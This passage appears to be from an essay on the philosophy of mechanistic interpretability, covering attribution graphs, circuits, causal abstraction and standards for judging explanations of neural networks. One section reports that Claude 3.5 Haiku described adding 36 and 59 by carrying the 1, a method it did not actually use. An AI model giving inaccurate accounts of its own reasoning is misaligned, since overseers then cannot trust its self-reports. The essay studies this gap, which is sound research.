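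The best-known candidates are *scaling laws*. Within a family of similar architectures, a network's loss on new data falls predictably as researchers increase its size, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The loss follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to one of these quantities raised to a fixed negative power. If the power were −0.1, making a network ten times larger would reduce its loss by about 21%, and halving the loss would take a network 1,024 times as large.

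Scaling laws can explain why one language model predicts text better than another, but only in the modest way that the 3-to-1 limit on making ATP explains why a cell short of oxygen makes less of it. Someone who didn't know that one model was ten times larger would learn something relevant. But a scaling law doesn't explain how the larger model makes better predictions. The loss is also an average over a lot of text, so we can't use the law to predict which questions the model will answer correctly. In this respect, the law resembles the psychological effects that Cummins thinks need explaining.

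Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the power. Several proposed explanations start from the data. In a simplified version of one, text contains many patterns, and the k-th most common occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.1. A network that has learned the n most common patterns still gets the others wrong, and their combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.1. If larger networks learn proportionately more patterns, a scaling law follows. Hempel would recognise this as an explanation of one regularity by others, but it would also make the scaling law depend on a fact about human writing. The architecture and training method may matter too. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict the power from such facts in realistic cases.

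Some regularities seem to depend less on architecture. Simon and colleagues report that image generators of quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks, or even on images and text, often represent things in similar ways, and the similarity tends to grow as the networks get better. If this holds up, it may be because the data have a common structure that any successful network has to learn. However, recent work has found that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Until they agree on a measure, it is premature to call the convergence a law and hard to say what such a law would explain.

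Even a successful learning mechanics would mostly explain different things than interpretability research does. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe averages and other broad features of training. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and think each field could help the other. A general theory might explain why training tends to produce certain kinds of parts, but researchers would still need to find out what those parts do in a given network.

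Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random weights, and all of them found the largest number by the same method. This regularity gives us good reason to expect that another network trained in the same way will use the method too. It is a narrow law, like the one about floating ice, and it holds for one architecture and one task. But it does not explain why training favours the method, and to see why the method works we still have to look at how attention increases with the size of a number and what the network copies.

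## Do explanations of neural networks consist of ordered stages?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The third condition introduces stages, because they hold that a causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". This is almost the same as what mechanists call productive continuity.

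An explanation is *model-level* if it is about the network itself and not the software around it. A chatbot, for example, also includes a program that picks the next word from the network's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool. Reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer might help explain the chatbot, but does not count as mechanistic interpretability on this definition. An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, whereas a rule of thumb might only help people predict its outputs. *Falsifiable* normally means that some test could show the explanation is wrong, which is close to Hempel's requirement that the premises have empirical content.

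Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with those that cite a correlation, such as the one between temperature and ice cream sales, or a purpose, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. They also contrast them with *nomological* explanations, which explain in terms of general laws "rather than in terms of a causal chain of events". This last contrast is too sharp, since the explanation of the mercury thermometer cites laws and also traces a causal chain. The contrast is more plausible if it means only that citing a law is not enough to make an explanation causal-mechanistic.

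### Finding the parts

The definition does not tell researchers how to find the stages. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) recommend strategies that mechanists such as Bechtel have described in biology. *Decomposition* breaks a task down into simpler ones, and *localisation* matches each simpler task to the part that performs it. Researchers can then try *recomposition*, rebuilding the mechanism from what they have learned.

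Both papers discuss research by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For each neuron in the early layers, Olah's team generated the image that activated it most strongly, and they used these images to sort the neurons into families. They then traced the connections from the neurons that respond to curves back to the input. They concluded that the first neurons detect edges, later ones combine edges into short lines, and even later ones combine those lines into curves. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but they could describe what it does in a few sentences.

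The team used artificial images to test whether these neurons responded only to particular curved objects, and found that they responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. One of the researchers also set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the account, and the new network responded to the same images much as InceptionV1 did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test. As with ARC's hand-built network, though, evidence that the trained network uses this procedure also has to come from its own connections.

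Rabiza applies Machamer and colleagues' terms to a whole image classifier. The set-up is the network's weights and an image. The intermediate activities are *convolution*, which slides small filters across the image, the ReLU operation, and *pooling*, which merges the outputs of neighbouring neurons. The termination condition is a probability for each class of object. This description is accurate, but it also fits an untrained network of the same design, which can't recognise anything. To explain why a trained network recognises a cat, we have to say what its filters detect. Kästner and Crook likewise say that researchers want to know the structure the network has learned, not the architecture its programmers chose.

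Rabiza also considers the objection that a neural network isn't a mechanism, because a description of one leaves out the hardware. He replies that such descriptions are "mechanism sketches" that omit the physical details on purpose. They differ from Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis, which lacked a step that nobody knew how to fill in. Leaving out the hardware is usually harmless, but Rabiza mentions exceptions, such as a large language model that runs too slowly on a smartphone.

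### Two circuits

A language model processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a set of activations for each one. Its *attention heads* copy information from one token's activations to another's. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the two heads make the model more likely to predict "Sally" next.

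Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a second circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it first identified the state as Texas or had memorised the answer.

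To find out, they used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces parts of the model with a stand-in, which here has 30 million features, and traces which features activate which others. The researchers draw the result as an *attribution graph* and group related features by hand, such as several about Texas.

Both circuits fit the mechanists' scheme:

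| | "... visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The weights and the text | The weights and the text |
| Intermediate | An early head marks "Sally" as having come after "Aunt". | Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. |
| Intermediate | A later head, working at the second "Aunt", matches it to this mark and attends to "Sally". | Features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. |
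| Intermediate | The same head copies "Sally" to the end of the text. | The Texas and capital features together activate features that favour "Austin". |
| Termination | "Sally" becomes more probable. | "Austin" becomes the most probable next word. |

In the first circuit, the stages must occur in order. The later head, called an *induction head*, has nothing to match until the early head has marked "Sally". In the second circuit, the Texas features must follow the Dallas features, but they can come before or after the features that favour naming a capital.

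### Testing the middle stages

The attribution graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

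The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, which they had found by changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt. The model now answered "Sacramento", although the text still mentioned Dallas. This is the best evidence that Texas is a real intermediate stage, because a model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin should not have changed its answer. The result also fits an account of representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Harding. On that account, activations represent something only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and researchers can change the activations to make the network misrepresent its input, as they did here when they made the model treat Dallas as a city in California.

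The experiments do not show how much the Texas stage normally contributes, because the researchers set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their normal values. Some of the agreement with the graph was also automatic. The researchers held the activations at their altered values up to a certain layer, so any direct effects on features there had to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on how the model's final output changed. Dallas is also one of their successes, and they say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

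Researchers have tested induction both by removing a stage and by supplying one. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), researchers removed the 1% or 3% of heads that were best at matching a token to its earlier occurrences, and concluded that these heads are essential when a language model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. This is evidence that the later stage matters, but it does not test the information that the early head leaves for that stage.

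*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) inserted activations from one layer of a partly trained network into a network with random weights. Heads in the partly trained network already marked what came before each token, but no head up to that layer was good at using the marks. After the insertion, the highest score for matching repeated tokens among the random network's later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So the marks make matching easier, even for heads that have not been trained to use them. But the score was still low, and the experiment does not show how much a trained network relies on the marks. A more direct test would be to move the mark from "Sally" to another name in a trained network and see whether the network continues with that name instead.

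### A stage that comes before its place in the text

The order of the stages can differ from the order of the words the model writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

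Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the next line with "habit". The suppression also changed words in the middle of the line, so the planned ending had affected more than the last word. Suppressing the features at any other point in the text had no effect. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

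This explanation is a sequence of stages that nobody could have inferred from the finished poem. The stages span several forward passes, because the model runs once for each token, whereas the step from Dallas to Austin happens within one pass. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because the stand-in lacked the relevant features.

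### Parallel paths and backups

Even in the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found that the path through Texas operates alongside a shortcut to the answer that skips Texas. Similarly, when somebody asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path leads from his name to "basketball", while another starts from the word "sport" and makes sports in general more likely as answers. They call such parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception".

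The explanations can still be called mechanistic, since Machamer and colleagues and Rabiza allow mechanisms to fork and join. But the shortcut is a reason not to call "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" *the* explanation. If the shortcut had most of the effect on the answer, this sequence would still be true, but it would describe a minor contribution.

Later work also found that the 2022 account of induction described only one of two routes. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words or phrases instead of single tokens. These heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, while the original kind is vital for copying nonsense. When the researchers removed the original kind, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

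Parallel routes make it harder to learn what a part does by removing it. If a surgeon removes one of your kidneys, the other takes on more of the work and your blood stays clean, but nobody concludes that the first kidney did nothing. Suppose one attention head adds 3 points to the score of the correct word, and removing it makes another head add 2 points more than before. The score then falls by only 1 point, and we would underestimate the first head's contribution. (The numbers are invented.)

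The two routes that Feucht and colleagues describe operate independently. The second route was active all along, and removing the first made its effect easier to see. By contrast, a backup that becomes active only after damage is not a stage of the normal process. We need to include it to explain why the network still gives a certain answer after losing a part, but not to explain why it usually gives that answer.

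### Silent features

Sometimes a model's answer depends on a feature that is not active. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him. They found that features for being unable to answer are active by default in such conversations. Features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress these default features, but were not active for Batkin.

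To explain why the model answers the question about Jordan, we therefore have to mention that something did not happen, just as we might explain a burglar alarm's silence by saying that somebody had switched it off. An attribution graph normally leaves this out because it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues say that the researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names. This works if researchers already suspect what to compare, but any prompt leaves tens of millions of features inactive.

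A sequence can include a stage at which one part stops another from acting, so the mechanists' scheme can accommodate these cases. But the method starts from what was active, so it can produce a sequence that looks complete but omits the stage that made the difference.

### What counts as a part?

A stage such as "the Texas features become active" does not refer to a single neuron or a group of neighbouring ones. Researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an arrangement they call *superposition*. Rabiza describes an earlier Anthropic study that divided a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, so each neuron has to take part in many of them.

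One could object that such a network has no parts with distinct roles for a mechanistic explanation to describe. Kästner and Crook answer that the parts need not be neurons or layers. They think networks divide into parts to different degrees, and that better methods can make more networks divisible. This is a good answer to the claim that mechanistic explanation is impossible. The swap from Texas to California supports their answer, because the researchers could change one feature of the computation in a predictable way.

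But the parts that researchers find also depend on their tools. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Features also tended to get narrower as the stand-in model got larger. So "the features for saying 'during' become active" is a stage only because researchers have grouped several features together.

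Franklin-Hall's division of a neuron into quarters raised the same problem. Successfully intervening on a group of features gives us some reason to treat it as a part, but a different grouping might pass the same test. Researchers also choose what kind of features to look for. For example, *Interactions between crosscoder features* trained for features with less overlap.

### Gaps in the sequence

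The stand-in does not reproduce the model's activations exactly, so Ameisen and colleagues add *error nodes* to the graph to make up the difference. These nodes affect later features but have no inputs in the graph, so they "pop out of nowhere". In one case, the model refused a request, written with scrambled letters, for a program that searches for passwords. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the words led to the refusal.

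An explanation of that refusal would clearly have a gap. But the successful examples also contain error nodes, and if every missing influence counted as a gap, none of these explanations would meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. It seems more reasonable to apply the requirement only to the steps an explanation describes. The Dallas explanation describes a path through Texas, and researchers can check each step of it even if other influences on the answer remain unknown.

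The method had a more basic gap when Ameisen and colleagues published it in March 2025. It takes the attention pattern as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. For the text about Aunt Sally, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the mark and the matching, which researchers studying induction had already discovered, and Ameisen and colleagues admit that this might count as a step backwards. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to the earlier "B" but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

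Even the Dallas explanation has a gap of this kind. It shows that the Dallas and Texas features affect the answer, but not why the model moved that information to the end of the sentence. We can take the attention pattern for granted if we want to know whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, but not if we want to know why it uses Dallas rather than some other city in a longer text.

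### A correct sum and a false story

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. In one, which estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which determines the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92.

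Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model computed the answer in this conversation, and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying.

The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 describes ordered stages without gaps, and it is a valid deduction because its steps imply that the answer is 95. It would be a good explanation of why 36 plus 59 equals 95, but it does not explain why the model answered 95, because the model did not follow those steps. Carrying the 1 requires adding the ones before finishing the tens, whereas the model works on the last digit and the approximate size of the sum in parallel. The account is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

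Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do sums separately. This would explain why it describes the method taught in schools. It also means the explanation can be wrong without any attempt to deceive.

The researchers have better evidence for their own account, because they can intervene on its stages. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in some lists of academic references, which contain no explicit sums. In one list, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. We would expect this change if the feature helps to determine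 the last digit.

The researchers' account is a simplified story too, and they say there is "almost always more to the mechanism than the narratives" they use to describe it. Its omissions could make the computation seem tidier than it is, but they don't make the account false in the way that the story about carrying is false.

### Stages of training

All the stages described so far occur when a trained network runs. Training also has stages, but they explain different things. For instance, Rabiza's list of a network's activities includes both activation and *backpropagation*, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight during training. A trained network needs activation but not backpropagation to produce an answer.

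In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned *modular addition*. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 was 7. The network soon gave the right answer for every pair of numbers it had trained on, but it did badly on other pairs until much later in training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

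The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them roughly as one would by turning a clock hand twice. Nanda and colleagues divided its training into three phases. First, the network memorised the training pairs. Then the circuit that adds angles gradually formed, but the memorised answers still interfered, so the network remained bad at new pairs. Finally, training removed the memorised answers because it penalised large weights, and the network quickly became good at new pairs.

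These phases help to explain why the network generalised so late, but they are not stages in how it computes that 100 plus 20 is 7. The network learned to memorise answers before it learned to add angles, which does not mean that it looks for a memorised answer before adding the angles.

The explanation of the delay resembles a historical narrative. Each phase follows partly from the one before and partly from a further fact, the penalty on large weights, much as in Hempel's account of genetic explanation. The explanation also depends on knowing how training turned out, because Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit's growth by looking for the angles that the finished network used. They could not have described the second phase this way while it was happening.

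But researchers can repeat training and change one thing at a time, which historians cannot do with a war. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes networks that got no credit in training for predicting tokens that induction could predict. These networks did not go through the abrupt changes seen in ordinary training, and they still matched repeated tokens, though more weakly. The researchers suggest that storing information at each token about what came before it is useful for other purposes, and that later heads can then use this information for matching.

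Chance also seems to play a part. When these researchers inserted the marks into a network with random weights, the heads that responded most were among the five best at matching after ordinary training. An explanation of why those particular heads do the matching may therefore have to mention the random weights they started with. We can leave those starting weights out when we explain how the heads continue "Aunt" with "Sally".

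## By what standards should explanations of neural networks be judged?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 describes carrying the 1. The model did not take those steps, but they give the right answer, so the explanation does well on *behavioural faithfulness*, the agreement between the outputs an explanation predicts and those the network gives. This standard is close to Hempel's view that an explanation should show that the outcome was to be expected, and it has the same trouble with cases like the barometer. A second network trained to imitate the first might predict its outputs almost perfectly, but nobody would know how either network works.

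### The same answers by different steps

A staircase light often has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Computer scientists call this rule *exclusive or*, or XOR. If a and b are each 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, either of these programs computes it:

```
Program A                      Program B
P = a or b                     R = a and not b
Q = a and b                    S = b and not a
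answer = P and not Q           answer = R or S
```

Program A checks that at least one switch is up, then rules out the case where both are. Program B checks separately for each way of having exactly one switch up. They give the same output on all four inputs, so we can't use behavioural faithfulness to choose between them.

Now take a small network for the same task:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

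y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network's answer is 1 if y is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With one switch up, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. With both up, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0.

Program A describes the middle of this computation correctly, since P is 1 exactly when h₁ is at least 1, and Q is 1 exactly when h₂ is 1. Program B does not, because R and S depend on which switch is up, while h₁ and h₂ depend only on how many are up.

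Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the standard that Program A meets *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation meets it to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. This is the mechanists' demand that an explanation describe the stages that really produce the result. Matching requires a rule that translates activations into the explanation's variables, because the numbers can differ, as when P is 1 and h₁ is 2. The definition leaves open which rules are acceptable.

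A complete record of a forward pass is perfectly faithful in this sense but explains little. Faithfulness in this sense also doesn't rule out explanations that cite a bystander. Suppose we add a neuron h₃ that always equals h₂ but has a weight of zero in the formula for y. A version of Program A that located Q in h₃ would match the activations just as well, although h₃ has no effect on the answer. In this respect h₃ is like the vibrating membrane in Franklin-Hall's neuron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to have the same causal structure as the network, which would rule out that version, but we can only check this by intervening.

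### Testing a circuit

Suppose we change the weight on h₃ from 0 to −2, so that y = h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃. The network still gives the right answers, but now h₃ is a backup for h₂. A researcher who did not know this might propose that the circuit for XOR consists of h₁ and h₂. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three criteria for judging such a proposal, which they take from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues.

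One standard is that the circuit should be sufficient, meaning that it behaves like the whole network when we delete everything else. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ meets this standard because it gets all four inputs right on its own.

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the network to keep behaving alike when we remove the same parts from both. Let C be the circuit, M the whole network, K any set of parts of the circuit, and F a measure of how well something does the task. The difference between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small for every K. If we delete h₂, the circuit gets only three of the four inputs right, because it answers 1 when both switches are up. The network still gets all four right because it also has h₃. The difference is 25 percentage points, so the circuit is incomplete.

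*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to matter, at least once some set of other parts has been removed. If we add h₃ to make the circuit complete, deleting h₂ alone makes no difference, but deleting h₂ after removing h₃ does, so h₂ meets the criterion.

These tests come from the interventionist view of causes that Woodward defends. They are good at finding backups, but a circuit can pass all of them while we misdescribe what its parts do. A circuit with 30 parts also has more than a billion sets K to check, so researchers usually settle for an approximation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a circuit cannot always satisfy all three criteria at once.

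### Changing the explanation and the network together

*Causal abstraction* also tests what the parts do. Return to the network with only h₁ and h₂, and to Program A, which has three variables besides its inputs: P, Q and the answer. In its basic form, the definition requires the following:

1. Each variable has its own neurons, which it shares with no other variable, and a rule translates their activations into its values.
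2. If we force any variables in the program to take certain values, and force the corresponding neurons to take corresponding activations, the program and the network give the same answer.

In practice, researchers take the new activations from another run of the network, a method they call an *interchange intervention*. For example, we run the network with both switches up, so that h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. We then replace h₂ with 0, its value when only one switch is up. Now y is 2, and the network's answer changes from 0 to 1. Program A's answer changes in the same way when we change Q from 1 to 0 and keep P at 1.

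Since h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2 and h₂ can be 0 or 1, we can check every combination:

| h₁ | h₂ | Happens without intervention? | y | Network's answer | P | Q | Program A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

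Program A passes. Its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which program and network agree, is 100%.

The bottom row shows why we need interventions. Suppose we replace the last line of Program A with "answer = 1 if P and Q differ". The new program gives the same output as the network in every ordinary run, and its intermediate values match the activations just as well. But when P is 0 and Q is 1, which happens only if somebody intervenes, the new program outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.

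*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a related test, *causal scrubbing*, which swaps in activations from other inputs in ways that should preserve the network's behaviour if the hypothesis is correct. Program A's answer, for instance, depends only on whether h₁ is at least 1, so swapping a 1 for a 2 should never change the answer, and it doesn't.

### Many explanations can pass

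Such tests would be most useful if only one explanation could pass them. To find out whether only one can, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits that could do the task alone, and found 85. For each circuit, they searched for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the neurons' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent their variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

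The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

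Some of these explanations are more compatible than they look. In the network with a backup, h₁ can do the task with either h₂ or h₃. Each of these two circuits is an incomplete description of the same network, so we don't have to choose between them, and both would fail the completeness test. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they passed interventions. However, interchange intervention accuracy does not require an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest adding that requirement. They doubt that simplicity could decide between explanations, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

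Their results cast doubt on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they weren't at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer and holds up under interventions, it would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. This is a good reason to think that such an explanation is at least partly right, but it doesn't follow that only one explanation can be. The network performs only one computation on each input, but there may be several equally good ways to divide that computation into variables.

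An explanation of a network may not need to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues describe as positing different underlying entities but making identical predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network make the same predictions for every intervention we might try, we can use either. But researchers usually test only a few interventions, and two explanations that make the same predictions for those may make different predictions for the next one.

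### When the translation does all the work

A more basic objection is that the definition of causal abstraction allows non-linear rules for translating activations into variables. Researchers often assume that a network stores a variable along a direction in its space of activations, so that a simple linear formula can extract it. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible rule is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Besides two technical conditions, they assume that every layer's activations preserve all the information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible answer.

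In the XOR network, Program B failed because h₁ and h₂ were the same whichever switch was up. Suppose the weight on b in h₁ were 1.01 instead of 1. Then h₁ would be 1 when only a is up and 1.01 when only b is up. The network would still output 1 in both cases, but a sufficiently flexible translation could use the difference of 0.01 to work out R and S. When we change R or S, the translation could also pick activations that lead to the output Program B requires. Program B would then pass the test because of what the translation computes, although the network does nothing with the difference.

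This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their candidate algorithm finds the repeated name and then chooses the other. They tested it on language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and trained a separate reversible network to translate between activations and the algorithm's variable. The algorithm achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. It could also match, though less well, the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

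Another task was to decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear translations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which might suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible translations, the drop disappeared. Accuracy also exceeded 80% in networks with random weights. For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of translation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the translations they trained.

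One remedy is to allow only linear translations. In the experiment with names, these were a much better test, because they came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model had learned the task. But there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear test would miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. The choice of tools raises the same issue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a *sparse autoencoder*, which redescribes activations as combinations of a few features at a time, already means assuming that features are linear.

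A better reply is that the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data, or that it would generalise to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues say that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting, in which the translation depends on perfect information about the network and its activations. This reply has some force, but the translations for the language models did work on sentences that the researchers had kept out of training. Those sentences were of the same kind as the training sentences, so a harder test would be, for example, to train a translation on sentences about gifts and try it on sentences about phone calls.

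*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that matching interventions is not enough to show what a network computes. It discusses the proposal that a variable must also play a central role in how the network generalises. It suggests that the right limits on translation may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. That seems reasonable, but it means causal abstraction can't be the whole standard.

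### Controls and benchmarks

The experiments on random networks suggest using such networks as a control. If an explanation fits a network with random weights as well as it fits the trained one, the fit is not evidence about what the trained network learned. Researchers can also apply the same tests to rival algorithms, and test an explanation on inputs unlike those they used to find it.

Explanations of a network can seem to disagree when they are the same interpretation with its variables matched to the network in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) groups these matchings together so that researchers don't count them as rivals. A test of explanations should also rule out trivial circuits. The paper notes that every network has one under its definition, because one can put the whole computation into a single variable and keep the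 others constant.

Other controls concern the intervention itself. In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations with those from another run. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists three assumptions they make when they do this: that their circuit includes every causal path, that patching does not activate a dormant path, and that their measure of behaviour captures what they care about. The paper argues that researchers should state such assumptions. For example, it says that a well-known 2023 study of how GPT-2 handles sentences like the one about Juana never claimed that its circuit included every path.

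Dormant paths matter because an intervention can succeed through one of them. Similarly, pushing a stalled car moves it but doesn't show you how the engine moves it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics said that a search method for causal abstractions misrepresented mechanisms in this way, and the method's defenders replied that its explanations still helped people predict and control the network. Both could be right, since they were applying different standards.

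Benchmarks ought to help us judge explanations, especially benchmarks that use networks whose workings the builders already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that existing ones cover either particular methods, such as SAEBench for sparse autoencoders, or artificial tasks, such as InterpBench. Success on an artificial network is encouraging, but a method may do worse on a large trained model that spreads its features over many neurons. We should also compare methods with simpler alternatives. On AxBench, another benchmark they cite, simple methods steered a language model better than sparse autoencoders did. This weakens the argument that we should believe in the autoencoders' features because they are useful, but it doesn't show that the features are unreal.

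### Virtues of a good explanation

When several explanations pass the tests, researchers must still choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend comparing their *explanatory virtues*, features they take to be signs of truth. They draw on probability theory, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Hempel's emphasis on laws. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between valid explanations.

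**Simplicity** can mean that an explanation mentions few things, that its description is short, or that a short program could generate it. These can conflict. Suppose one explanation of some activations uses two features from a dictionary of a million, and another uses three features from a dictionary of a thousand. The first uses fewer features, but naming them takes about 40 bits (20 each), while naming the three in the second takes about 30 (10 each). Simplicity is also a doubtful sign that an explanation is true, because training does not have to produce a simple computation.

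An explanation is **hard to vary** if we cannot easily alter its details without spoiling it. Deutsch's example of one that is easy to vary is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter is sad whenever her daughter Persephone is with Hades. We could replace these characters with others and make the same predictions. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted is hard to vary, and it also correctly implies that Australia has winter when Greece has summer.

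Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this virtue using a score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the data, minus the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. Suppose an explanation takes 50 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024. The base-2 logarithm of that probability is −10, so the score is −10 − 50 = −60. Adding an 8-bit exception that doubles the probability lowers the score to −9 − 58 = −67. If the exception instead raised the probability to 1 in 2, the score would rise to −1 − 58 = −59, and the original explanation would not be hard to vary.

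The definition does not quite capture the idea. By this definition, the myth is easy to vary because we can delete the gods and still predict that it gets cold once a year. But the prediction alone might then be hard to vary, even though it doesn't explain winter.

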